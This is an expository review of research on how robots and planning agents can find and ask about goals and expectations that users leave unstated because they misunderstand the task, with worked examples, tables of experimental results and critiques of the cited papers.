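Asking the person an open question would be much simpler than this procedure, and experiments on human decisions suggest how well it would work. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students who were choosing a summer internship to list everything that mattered to them in the choice, and gave them a week to think. The researchers then showed them 29 possible objectives. On average, the students marked 14.8 as relevant but had left 7.9 of those off their own lists. They rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance, against 7.4 for the ones they had listed. To check that the students weren't simply approving whatever they saw, the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned, and it scored only 2.9.

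The wording of an open question makes a large difference to whether people add goals they left out. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship and then let them add to their lists. Of the students just asked to review the list for anything they had missed, 20 percent added something. Of those who first read that people typically list less than half of their important objectives, 88 percent did. A robot that asks "Is that all?" might do better to mention that most people forget a few things.

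But these students had forgotten things they knew. No warning would lead the owner to mention the balcony door, because the owner thinks it shuts itself. The owner can still answer "Would you mind if the door stayed open?" without knowing how the door behaves, because the answer depends only on what they would prefer.

The robot also can't count on one such question to remind the person of their other objectives. In another of the 2010 experiments, Bond and colleagues gave some students four sample objectives. Not counting those four, these students listed no more objectives than a group without samples, and they later recognised more that they had missed.

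### How hard the problem is

Mechergui and Sreedharan proved that goal alignment is at least as hard as ordinary planning by showing how to turn any planning problem into a goal alignment problem. The planning problem's goal becomes the user's full goal. The user's mistaken model has one extra action, which needs no preparation and achieves the whole goal at once, and the user's plan consists of that action. The robot may ask about every fluent. It can solve this goal alignment problem exactly when the original planning problem has a solution, so a method that could always solve goal alignment problems could also solve planning problems.

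Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though solving it may take a huge amount of time. Goal alignment is therefore PSPACE-hard. Letting the robot ask unlimited questions doesn't help in this construction, because a robot that knows the full goal must still find out whether any plan reaches it. This is a worst-case result, and planners can solve many practical problems quickly.

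### Twenty-five planning problems

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 problems from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. They took five from each of five domains: stacking blocks (Blocksworld), delivering packages by truck (Driverlog) or by truck and plane (Logistics), moving passengers by lift (Elevators), and exploring a planet (Rover). They used the competition's goal as the full goal and deleted one randomly chosen fluent from it to make the stated goal. To make the user's model, they randomly deleted preconditions and some effects of actions, so that the user thought the task easier than it was. They ran each problem ten times.

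The table gives totals over the five problems in each domain. The second column shows how many questions it would take to ask about every unstated fluent in the user's end state.

| Domain | Unstated fluents | Questions asked, on average | Problems that needed no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 26.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Driverlog | 117 | 14.1 | 4 of 5 |
| Elevators | 123 | 20.7 | 3 of 5 |
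| Logistics | 62 | 30.9 | 2 of 5 |
| Rover | 267 | 29.3 | 4 of 5 |
| Total | 598 | 121.0 | 13 of 25 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could achieve everything in the user's end state and asked no questions. It took about a second on most of these, and the slowest of all 25 problems took about 35 seconds.

The results on the other 12 problems are less encouraging. The robot asked 121 questions about their 192 unstated fluents, or 63 percent of the maximum. One Rover problem took 29 questions on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan compared their algorithm only with asking about everything. If a single unwanted fluent were the obstacle, a robot asking in random order would reach it about halfway through the list. The ranking may therefore add little to the savings from knowing when to stop asking.

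In Blocksworld, the robot avoided only three of 29 questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that the domain's end states contain few fluents. Conflicts between fluents may also play a part. A user who doesn't realise that stacking one block on another covers the lower one will expect the lower block to stay clear. The robot can't stack the blocks and keep the lower one clear, so it has to ask.

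No people took part in the tests, and the experimenters chose the missing fluent at random, regardless of what the simulated user believed. The tests measure how many questions the algorithm needs, but not how often real users' plans reveal what they left out.

### What the guarantee rests on

The algorithm finds a satisfactory plan whenever one exists, because in the worst case it asks about everything in the user's end state. This guarantee depends on the robot knowing the user's model. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks the owner knows that the balcony door stays open. When it simulates the owner's plan, the door is open at the end, so the robot never asks whether the owner wants it shut. More questions won't reveal the mistake, because they all come from that simulated end state. The robot and the user must also describe the world with the same fluents, though Mechergui and Sreedharan think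 other methods could relax that requirement.

The user's answers also have to be right. If the user misunderstands the question and insists on the ladder, the robot reports that no plan exists and makes no tea. If they wrongly say that the leaves don't matter, the robot may use the poor ones.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested four language models on a version of this problem. They generated 500 problems in five planning domains and gave each language model the stated goal, the user's plan, and the robot's and user's planning models. The language model had to name the full goal exactly. None of the four asked a question unless the instructions told it to. When they did ask, another language model played the user. It sometimes gave false answers even though it had been given the full goal, such as saying that the list of stated goals was complete.

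The answers helped in some domains but not in others. Google's Gemma 4 named the full goal correctly in 13 percent of the Blocksworld problems without asking and in 42 percent after asking. In the Rover domain, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 fell from 52 to 37 percent. After asking, both models more often added fluents that the user didn't want. Sikes and Sreedharan counted goals with these additions as wrong, although the planning algorithm can tolerate an unwanted fluent if the robot can achieve it. They didn't measure how often the simulated user was mistaken, so the effect of its errors is unclear.

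In their 2023 preprint, Mechergui and Sreedharan also assume that the user cares only about the final state. Extra fluents such as *no pot moved* can still describe how the robot gets there, but somebody has to think of them in advance, and each one gives the robot another thing to achieve or ask about. In later work, Mechergui and Sreedharan also let the agent ask about states along the way.

The other assumption, which is often false, is that a robot that can achieve each fluent separately can achieve them all together. If the only milk in the house is in a sealed carton, the robot can put milk in the tea or leave the carton sealed, but not both. The version published in 2024 drops this assumption and requires only that the probabilities be independent, meaning that learning the user wants one fluent doesn't change how likely they are to want another. Both assumptions affect only the estimated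 value of a question. The algorithm always looks for a plan that achieves all the required fluents together, so a wrong estimate may make the robot ask extra questions but won't make it accept a plan that fails the user.

The algorithm also treats each condition, such as *ladder used*, as either required or irrelevant. It can't represent the preference of a user who wants the robot to use the ladder but would still rather have tea without it than no tea. A reward function could express that preference, and Mechergui and Sreedharan suggested extending their approach to tasks with rewards and random outcomes.

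## Two switches the user has confused: when no reward function can be right

Rewards raise a difficulty that simple goals don't. Suppose an owner who is leaving for a month wants a robot to throw two switches in the cellar. The left one turns off the boiler and the right one turns off the pump. The robot runs on an electric rail, and one of the switches also cuts the power to the rail. If the robot throws that switch first, it is stuck and can't throw the other. The owner believes the left switch cuts the rail's power, when in fact the right switch does.

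The robot only has to decide where to go first, because the rail carries it on from the safe switch to the other one. The owner expects it to go right and then left, but it needs to go left first. If the owner states the goal "boiler off and pump off", a planner that knows how the switches work will find the correct order. If the owner instead gives the robot points for being at each switch, no choice of points will both look right to the owner and work in the cellar.

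### Describing what the user expects

Sreedharan and Mechergui (2024), in *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch*, treat a reward function as the user's attempt to get a certain kind of behaviour. They describe that behaviour by how often the agent visits each state. The *occupancy frequency* of a state s under a policy is

x(s) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s at step t)

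The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later visits count less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that leaves its dock at once and then stays at one switch forever has an occupancy frequency of 1 at the dock and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 at the switch. A policy's total reward is the sum, over all states, of each state's occupancy frequency times its reward.

An expectation limits the occupancy frequency x of a group of states. "Never enter the nursery" means x = 0 for the nursery, and "go to the left switch" means x > 0 for that switch. The limit can also be a number other than zero, such as spending at most a tenth of the time in the hall. The *expectation set* contains everything the user expects of the behaviour, so it serves as the full goal.

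A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy the user thinks the agent might choose under it meets all the expectations in the user's model. It is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal in the agent's model breaks an expectation in that model. A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it meets all the expectations in the agent's model. The agent's task is to find such a policy or recognise that none exists.

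### Why no choice of points works

Let L be the reward for each step at the left switch and R the reward for each step at the right switch. The reward for each step at the dock is zero.

| First move | In the owner's model | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Stuck at the left switch: 9L | Left, then right: 0.9L + 8.1R |
| Right | Right, then left: 0.9R + 8.1L | Stuck at the right switch: 9R |

The reward looks right to the owner only if going right first is worth more in the owner's model, which requires 0.9R + 8.1L > 9L, or R > L. The robot throws both switches in reality only if going left first is worth more, which requires 0.9L + 8.1R > 9R, or L > R, contradicting the first condition.

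Equal rewards don't help. The owner might trust the robot to break the tie by going right, but in reality both routes are then optimal, and one of them leaves the boiler on. Giving the first move a bonus of c for going right rather than left doesn't help either, because c + 0.9(R − L) would have to be positive for the owner and negative for the cellar.

Sreedharan and Mechergui prove the general result that, for some pairs of models and some expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. A robot in the cellar could therefore learn the owner's reward function perfectly and still fail. If the owner chose R = 2 and L = 1, that is their true reward in the only sense available, since it produces exactly the behaviour they want in the world as they picture it. A reward that worked in reality would look like a mistake to them. Sreedharan and Mechergui conclude that this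 rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which look for one reward function that fits both the imagined and the actual task. Unlike the reward function, the expectation that the robot will visit both switches carries over from one model to the other.

The theorem covers fewer tasks than this conclusion suggests. If the user wants the robot to reach one particular state and avoid certain others, and both models allow it, a shared reward function always exists. It gives a point for each step in the goal state and subtracts a large enough penalty for each step in a forbidden one, so an optimal policy in either model reaches the goal and avoids the forbidden states. The cellar is different because it has two goal states and the robot's position doesn't show which switches it has already thrown. If each state also recorded which switches had been thrown, the owner could reward "both switches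 thrown", which works in both models. Sreedharan and Mechergui mention adding such records to express wishes about the order of visits.

Even when a shared reward function exists, the user may not choose it, just as Alice had no reason to include a penalty for lava.

### Two lists from the user's model

Sreedharan and Mechergui's algorithm therefore works out what the user may have expected and tries to meet those expectations. It assumes the robot knows the user's model, that the user expects some optimal policy without knowing which, and that each expectation is either to visit a state or to avoid it.

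A robot moves on a floor of six cells in two rows of three. It starts at the bottom left, and the goal is at the bottom right, where it earns one point per step. The user thinks the robot can drive straight along the bottom row, but a crate blocks the middle cell. The only way round is through the three cells of the top row.

The algorithm uses *linear programs*, which maximise or minimise a weighted sum of variables subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Here the variables are the occupancy frequencies. To keep them consistent, one constraint for each state requires the visits to that state to equal the discounted visits arriving from any state, including itself, plus one if the robot starts there.

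The robot first finds the highest total reward possible in the user's model, which is 8.1 on the six-cell floor. It then considers only policies that earn this total and runs two tests on each state.

- It makes the visits to the state as large as possible. If the largest value is zero, no optimal policy goes there, and the state joins the *avoid list*.
- It requires the visits to the state to be zero. If the program then has no solution, every optimal policy goes there, and the state joins the *visit list*.

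On the six-cell floor, the whole bottom row is on the visit list and the whole top row is on the avoid list. If the reward function is human-sufficient, the lists include every cell the user wants visited or avoided, because the user would have rejected the reward function if any optimal policy under it missed a cell they wanted visited or crossed one they had forbidden. But the lists usually also include cells the user doesn't care about, which here may be the entire top row.

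A cell that only some optimal policies cross is on neither list. The user has already accepted that the robot might go there, so the robot can enter it without asking.

Sreedharan and Mechergui give two reasons not to treat high-reward states as goals and low-reward states as forbidden, though doing so would be simpler. People often use rewards to hint at how to do a task, so a high-reward state may be only an intermediate step. People also leave out states they think the robot is certain to reach or can never reach.

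### Asking about the conflicts

The robot now looks for a policy in its own model that respects both lists. A third linear program allows it to break an entry at a cost, by giving each listed state s a *slack* d(s) of zero or more. The program makes the sum of the slacks as small as possible, subject to

x(s) = d(s) for each state on the avoid list

x(s) + d(s) ≥ ε for each state on the visit list

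If every slack is zero, the robot has found a policy that respects both lists, and it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise it asks about each state with positive slack: "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" The robot makes the entries the user confirms firm constraints and deletes the others. It then solves the program again. If the firm constraints leave no solution, it reports that it can't do what the user expects.

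The small positive number ε is a correction. Sreedharan and Mechergui print the second constraint with zero in its place, and they do the same for goals the user has confirmed. But visits and slacks are never negative, so every policy meets that constraint. On the six-cell floor, a robot that never moved would satisfy the printed program with no slack and without asking any questions. In their proof, a goal state gets positive slack when the robot can't reach it, so they evidently intended a positive bound. The exact expectation is x(s) > 0, but linear programs can't use strict inequalities, so the constraint needs a fixed positive number.

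Let ε be 0.5. The crate makes the bottom middle cell unreachable, so that cell gets a slack of 0.5. Giving up on the goal would add another 0.5. Sending the robot round often enough to meet the bound adds only about 0.19, from visits to the top row, so the program returns the detour. The robot then asks four questions: whether it has to pass through the bottom middle cell, and whether it has to avoid each of the three top cells. If the user says no to all four, it can take the detour. If the user wants it to stay off a rug in the top middle cell, the next round shows that the goal is out of reach. The robot then asks whether it must reach the goal and, if the user says yes, reports failure.

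With ε set to 0.5, the robot could wait 24 steps before leaving and still meet the bound, because leaving at once would give it an occupancy frequency of 6.56 at the goal. A higher ε would prevent this, and so would choosing the policy with the most stated reward from those that meet the bound. But if ε is too high, the robot will reject a long route that the user would have accepted.

Another gap in the printed procedure is that it reports failure as soon as both lists are empty, even though the user's last answer may have just made a policy acceptable. The robot should solve the program once more before reporting failure.

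The program also minimises visits to doubtful cells rather than questions to the user. It may therefore choose a route that passes quickly through several doubtful cells over one that stays a long time in a single doubtful cell, even though the first route requires more answers from the user.

### An earlier way to ask about side effects

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) had already studied which questions a robot should ask about side effects. Their robot doesn't model the user's beliefs. It divides the features of its surroundings, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is shut, into those it may change, those it must not change and those it isn't sure about. It leaves a feature it isn't sure about alone until the user gives permission.

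In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot has to cross an office to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes go through a closed door, and some of these also require moving a box that may contain something fragile. The robot works out the best policy for every possible combination of permissions. The researchers call these the *dominating policies*. Only features that at least one dominating policy changes are worth asking about, which here means the carpet, the door and two boxes, but not a third box or another door.

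The robot may ask a single query about at most k features. It chooses the query with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a different query:

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

Here c is the set of features the user would in fact allow the robot to change, and u(q, c) is the value of the best policy the robot can safely use after asking q.

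Suppose the carpet route is worth 10 points, the route through the door alone 6, and a roundabout route that changes nothing 2. The robot may ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits but the door would have been fine. The robot then gets 2 instead of 6, a regret of 4. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is off limits but the carpet would have been fine. The robot then gets 2 instead of 10, a regret of 8. So it should ask about the carpet. Asking about a box wouldn't help, because the routes past the boxes also need the door.

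Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 randomly generated six-by-six grids with ten carpets each. Their algorithm found the query with the smallest maximum regret, while a faster greedy method often did worse when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few. The weak point is that, in the worst case, the number of dominating policies doubles with every relevant feature.

The 2018 method assumes that the robot already knows one safe way to do the task. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops that assumption and has the robot ask about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or establishes that none exists. Suppose one route needs permissions A and B, another needs A and C, and the user has a 50 percent chance of granting A and a 60 percent chance of granting each of B and C. A robot that starts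 with the likeliest permission on the likeliest route asks 2.24 questions on average. One that starts with A asks 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes. The paper's linear program maximises the reward subject to a minimum occupancy frequency for the goal states, a requirement the robot can't meet by staying at its starting point.

Both methods treat anything the user hasn't mentioned as forbidden. A robot that knows the user's model can sometimes do better, because it can tell which side effects the user already expected and accepted.

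### Tests in five grid worlds

Sreedharan and Mechergui tested their algorithm on five kinds of grid. In each task, the simulated user wanted the robot to reach a goal cell and avoid some randomly chosen cells, and the user's model was slightly wrong. In Walkway, the user didn't know the robot could use a movable walkway. In Obstacles and Puddle, the user was wrong about the obstacles or the terrain. In Four Rooms, the user might think the robot couldn't use certain doors, and in Maze, the user was wrong about which paths were open. Each kind of grid had four sizes, with five random versions of each size. The table gives averages for the smallest and largest sizes.

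| World | Grid | Questions | Time (seconds) | Expectations the baseline broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 4 × 4 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 138.6 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 4 × 4 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 134.5 | 6.0 |
| Four Rooms | 5 × 5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225.0 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 5 × 5 | 3.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 |
| | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 132.5 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 3 × 3 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
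| | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35.3 | 1.4 |

The robot asked far fewer questions than there were cells. Even in the largest Walkway grid, it asked 14.3 questions for 121 cells, or about 12 percent as many questions as cells. But the numbers varied a lot between random versions, and fourteen questions is still a lot for one errand. Sreedharan and Mechergui report no broken expectations for their own algorithm because they rely on its guarantee, which holds only if the bound for the goal states is positive.

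The baseline was a much simplified form of inverse reward design that didn't infer which reward functions the user might have meant. It gave a high reward to every state on the visit list and a negative reward to every state on the avoid list, then found the best policy. It took less than a second, not counting the time needed to make the lists, and it couldn't ask questions.

On the six-cell floor, this baseline would never leave its starting point. Every optimal policy visits the starting cell, so that cell is on the visit list and earns the same reward as the goal. Staying there earns more than crossing three penalised cells for the same reward elsewhere. The comparison can't show whether the original inverse reward design, with its range of candidate rewards, would have done better or worse in the tests.

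The tests also do not illustrate the theorem. Each task had one goal cell and some cells to avoid, so whenever success was possible in both models, some reward function was right in both. The baseline failed because it treated every guess about the user's expectations as fact and had no way to check them.

Sreedharan and Mechergui also ran the minimax-regret method, with every feature unknown and two features per query. It solved none of the problems within the 30-minute limit, because it spent most of that time calculating dominating policies. This shows that the method scales badly, but it is little evidence of how good its questions are. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for a handful of unknown features and had tested it with ten.

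### What the robot needs to know first

Like goal alignment, the algorithm relies on the robot knowing the user's model. It also needs an account of how the user thinks the robot plans. A robot that wrongly believed the user knew about the crate would leave the top row off the avoid list and drive over the rug without asking.

Sreedharan and Mechergui suggest that the robot could learn the user's model from the user's behaviour, but behaviour reflects both wishes and beliefs. Someone who keeps a robot off a safe shortcut may dislike the shortcut or may wrongly think it dangerous. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, studied this confusion in people's feedback, which most reward-learning methods interpret as if the person understood the task correctly. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior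 for Scalable Oversight*, also want to use people's beliefs to interpret their feedback, but they don't think it is realistic to model those beliefs precisely.

Users don't always expect an optimal policy, either. Sreedharan and Mechergui describe an extension for users who may expect any policy that is good enough. The avoid list then has to include every state that at least one such policy misses, and the visit list has to include every state that at least one such policy reaches. Many states would be on both lists, and since the robot can't both visit and avoid a state, it would have to ask more questions.

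The number of states is a further obstacle. A 12-by-12 grid has 144 states and needs 288 linear programs just to make the two lists, and a household described by 20 fluents has more than a million states. It is also awkward to ask the owner of such a household about states, because each state specifies everything at once. An owner can say whether they would mind an open door, but would struggle to say whether they would mind the door being open while the can is half full and the robot is in the hall.

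The definitions allow much richer expectations than the algorithm can infer. A user might accept one trip across the lawn but not ten, or a small chance of a spill but not a large one. The two lists can't express either wish. Like goal alignment, they also leave out wishes the user has given up on as impossible, such as having the fern moved.

A later paper, *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025), addresses part of this problem by focusing on subgoals that the user never stated because their picture of the task differs from the agent's. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* uses "expectation alignment" in a different sense, to mean how well a chatbot's answers meet what users hoped for, and introduces a benchmark to measure this.

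## A tourist bound for the museum: wishes the user thought could not be missed

A tourist asks an agent for a route to the art museum. Every route the tourist knows of crosses the river and runs through the city centre. They would like to see the centre, but they don't mention it because they think every route passes through it. Roadworks have closed some of the streets, so the agent sends the tourist underground on the metro, and they arrive at the museum without seeing any of the city.

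The tourist example comes from *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, by Silvia Tulli, Stylianos Vasileiou, Mohamed Chetouani and Sarath Sreedharan, which studies wishes that users leave out because they think the result is bound to happen. The owner's wish for a shut balcony door is another such wish. In this paper, the agent needs only a set of models that includes the user's, whereas goal alignment, the method for the robot asked for tea, requires the agent to know exactly what the user believes.

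### What every known route has in common

A *bottleneck state* is a state that lies on every path from the start to the goal. The river crossing and the city centre are bottlenecks in the tourist's model but not in the agent's, because the metro runs beneath them.

*Implicit subgoals* are the bottlenecks in the user's model that the user wants the agent to visit on the way. If the tourist cares about the centre but not about the river, only the centre is an implicit subgoal. A policy achieves the implicit subgoals if, in the agent's model, every path it can take to the goal passes through all of them. A bus that goes through the centre on some days and around it on others doesn't meet this condition.

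This definition covers fewer wishes than the visit list in the last section, which contained every state that all *optimal* policies visit. Suppose the tourist knows of a ring road around the centre but assumes that nobody would take it. The centre is then not a bottleneck, so the agent never asks about it, even though the tourist left it out for much the same reason as before. The method also has no avoid list. A tourist who hates being underground but has never heard of the metro won't think to rule it out, and the agent won't ask about it.

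### Candidates from several possible maps

The agent doesn't know which map of the city the tourist has in mind, so it finds the bottlenecks in each possible user model and combines them into one list of every state that might be an implicit subgoal.

There could be infinitely many possible models, because tourists may differ in how likely they think a bus is to break down. But bottlenecks depend only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. Tulli and colleagues therefore use *determinization*, which replaces each action that has several possible outcomes with several actions that each have one certain outcome. "Take the bus" becomes one action that always reaches the centre and another that always ends in a breakdown. The possible paths stay the same, so the bottlenecks do too. If there are finitely many states and actions, there are also finitely many of these simplified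 models.

That number can still be enormous. Among 16 places there are 16 × 16 = 256 possible moves, counting staying put, and each may or may not exist, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible maps, or about 10⁷⁷. A list pooled from all of them would also be useless. For any place in the city, some map has its only road to the museum running through that place, so every place would be a candidate. Tulli and colleagues rightly call it a weak assumption that the user's model is somewhere in the set, but the agent can't learn anything from the set unless it is small. They suggest that the agent could learn a smaller set, and their simulations use between 5 and 20 models.

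The agent tests whether the centre is a bottleneck in one of these models by solving a small planning problem. It might get 1 point for reaching the museum and lose 2 for entering the centre. If every path runs through the centre, going to the museum loses points overall, so the best policy is to stay at the hotel and score zero. If the best policy scores more than zero, some path avoids the centre.

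The agent then works out which candidates it can visit on a single trip. It has to remember which ones it has already visited, so each candidate doubles the number of states. With six candidates, a grid of 64 states becomes a problem with 4,096. If the agent can visit every candidate and still reach the museum, it does so without asking anything.

### Why the closed bridge comes first

Suppose the tourist may want to visit any of three places on the way: the old bridge, the central square and the market. The bridge is closed. The agent can send the tourist through the square or the market, but not both, because the museum would shut first. The tourist wants to visit each place with probability one half, independently of the others.

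Like the robot that was asked for tea, the agent stops asking once the tourist insists on something it can't do, or once it can visit every candidate the tourist hasn't ruled out.

If the agent asks about the bridge first, there is a one-in-two chance that the tourist wants it, in which case the agent reports after one question that no route will do. Otherwise it asks about the square. If the tourist doesn't care about the square, the agent goes through the market after two questions, without asking whether the tourist wants that. If the tourist does want the square, the agent also has to ask about the market, which makes three questions in total.

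Now suppose the agent asks about the square first. If the tourist doesn't care about it, the agent asks about the bridge and can stop after either answer. If the tourist wants the square, the agent also asks about the bridge. It can stop if the tourist wants that too, but otherwise it needs a third question, about the market.

| What the tourist wants | Chance | Questions, bridge first | Questions, square first |
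|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge, whatever else they want | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| The square but not the bridge | 1/4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither the bridge nor the square | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.75 | 2.25 |

An agent that asks about all three candidates always needs three questions. Stopping early therefore saves 0.75 questions on average, and starting with the bridge saves another 0.5. The extra 0.5 comes entirely from tourists who want the bridge. The agent can't satisfy them, but asking about the bridge first lets it find that out sooner.

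Tulli and colleagues prove that an agent can always ask first about the candidates it can't reach, in any order, without raising the expected number of questions. The agent can never finish successfully without asking about the bridge, so delaying that question helps only if other answers show first that the task is impossible. One "yes" about the bridge is enough to show this, but the other questions would take at least two answers, because the agent can reach either the square or the market on its own.

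The result also makes the questions easier to plan. At any moment each candidate is wanted, unwanted or not yet discussed, so ten candidates give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 situations. If five of the ten are out of reach, the agent can ask about those first and plan only for the other five, which give 3⁵ = 243 situations.

The proof holds only if "wanted" and "not wanted" are equally likely. The 2025 preprint states this condition, but the version published in 2026 leaves it out. Zhang and colleagues had already given an example with the same structure and unequal odds in their work on finding a safe policy. In the museum example, suppose the tourist wants the bridge with probability 10 percent and the square and the market with probability 90 percent each. Starting with the bridge now takes 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the square, and going on to the market if the tourist wants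 the square, takes 1 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.09. This order takes fewer questions because the tourist very probably wants both places, and two answers are enough to show that the agent can't manage both.

Equal odds are also a pessimistic assumption. If five candidates are out of reach and the tourist wants each with probability one half, there is only a 1 in 32 chance that the tourist wants none of them. The agent would expect to give up on nearly every such trip, and it asks fewer questions partly because it gives up early.

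Tulli and colleagues' agent tries first to ask as few questions as possible, and prefers a shorter route only when choosing between strategies that need equally many questions. If the bridge were open and a four-hour walk covered all three places, the agent would choose the walk without asking, even if the tourist would gladly have answered one question and taken the metro. Tulli and colleagues suggest testing whether people would accept more questions if this made the agent more efficient.

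### Mazes, rooms, puddles and rocks

The simulations used four kinds of grid. Maze has randomly placed obstacles, and Four Rooms has four quadrants joined by doorways. Puddle penalises the robot for crossing water, and Rocks contains valuable rocks to collect and dangerous ones to avoid. For the smaller grids, Tulli and colleagues used 20 possible user models, put obstacles in 10 percent of the cells and ran each configuration three times. They compared their strategy with that of a robot that asked about every candidate.

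| World | States | Questions, planned strategy | Questions, every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 16 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| | 36 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| | 64 | 3.2 | 11.6 |
| Four Rooms | 16 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| | 36 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| | 64 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Puddle | 16 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| | 36 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Rocks | 16 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| | 36 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

In the 64-state maze, the strategy cut the number of questions by 72 percent, and the results were similar in the largest Puddle and Rocks grids. In the largest Four Rooms grid, it didn't cut any. The user models there had only 1.6 bottlenecks on average, compared with 5.8 in the maze, so there were few questions to leave out.

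Some figures for the smaller grids are hard to interpret. For Four Rooms with 16 states, the paper lists a reduction of 0.0 percent next to averages of 2.0 and 3.7 questions. Those averages imply a reduction of 46 percent, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The text also calls the reduction in that grid highly significant (p < 0.001), but the chart with the same p-value plots running time, not the number of questions.

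As in the tests of goal alignment, the only comparison is with asking about everything, so the saving could come almost entirely from stopping early rather than from the order of the questions. A comparison with a robot that asked in random order and stopped as soon as it could would have tested the theorem better. Tulli and colleagues also don't report how often their robot found a workable route and how often it gave up, though both outcomes end the questions.

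Computation time is a more immediate limit. In the 64-state grids, the robot took more than five minutes to narrow down the candidates, and a real city has far more than 64 places. Finding the bottlenecks in a maze took under 2 seconds with 10 percent obstacles and 27 seconds with 15 percent.

### Fifty-four people choose a robot

Tulli and colleagues also recruited 54 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and asked each which of two robots they would buy. XR35 asked about every possible location or action, while ST55 asked a single question about a bottleneck the algorithm picked out. Participants saw each robot ask its questions and then watched a video of it doing the task.

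Twenty-eight participants had a tour guide. They wanted to visit a museum and pass the port on the way. The port seemed unavoidable because they believed they would need a ferry. XR35 asked them 22 questions. The other 26 participants had an office assistant that fetched coffee. They expected dark roast from the shelf because they believed the robot couldn't get into the fridge or pantry, where the light roast was. XR35 asked five questions in this scenario.

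| Scenario | Questions asked by XR35 and ST55 | Chose ST55 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tour guide | 22 and 1 | 20 of 28 (71.4%) | 0.03 |
| Office assistant | 5 and 1 | 17 of 26 (65.4%) | 0.16 |
| Both | | 37 of 54 (68.5%) | 0.009 |

A clear majority preferred ST55, although the result for the office assistant alone could be due to chance. But ST55 differed from XR35 both in asking a well-chosen question and in asking only one. Someone who dislikes being questioned would choose ST55 even if its one question were irrelevant. If people preferred ST55 only because it asked fewer questions, the preference should be stronger where XR35 asked 22 questions than where it asked five. It was, by six percentage points, but with so few people a difference of that size means very little. Testing a third robot that asked one badly chosen question would have separated the two explanations.

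Other experiments have kept the number of questions fixed. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had people teach a robot arm and then answer ten questions, each about which of two movements they preferred. The researchers varied only how the robot chose its questions and whether it told people what to pay attention to. The robot learned people's preferences better when it asked about what the teaching had left unclear. Telling people what to pay attention to also helped, and doing both helped most. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, scored conversations for the effort they demand, with higher scores for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human judges agreed with the score 75 percent of the time about which took more effort. The choice of question therefore matters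 to people and to what a robot learns, and it plausibly mattered for ST55 too, though the study of the two robots can't show how much.

The researchers also gave participants both the wish and the mistaken belief, so participants didn't have to leave anything unsaid themselves. The study compares two ways of asking about an unstated wish, but it doesn't show how often people's unstated wishes are ones they think any way of doing the task would fulfill.

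### When the answers are wrong

The theory assumes that users always answer correctly, and Tulli and colleagues expect people to do so in most simple situations. But their participants gave the expected answer only 68.1 percent of the time and made an average of 4.08 mistakes each. Between 96 and 100 percent got the questions about loading coffee beans wrong, and 86 percent made a mistake about visiting a station called D4. The paper also reports that 18.6 percent made two mistakes or fewer and 42.4 percent made exactly four, though these percentages fit a group of 59 people, not 54.

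These may not all have been mistakes about what people wanted, because Tulli and colleagues compared the answers with the best way for the robot to do the task, not with each person's wishes. Someone who asks for dark roast when light roast would be quicker may be right about their own taste. The researchers take the mismatches as evidence that people's assumptions differ from the robot's. This supports the premise of the method, but it doesn't show that people's answers about their wishes can be trusted.

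Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, measured errors more directly. They gave online shoppers a product to look for and had them read its description. A search system then asked whether various terms were relevant to the product. The shoppers answered 17.3 percent of the questions wrongly and were unsure about another 9.6 percent. They got a few questions wrong almost every time.

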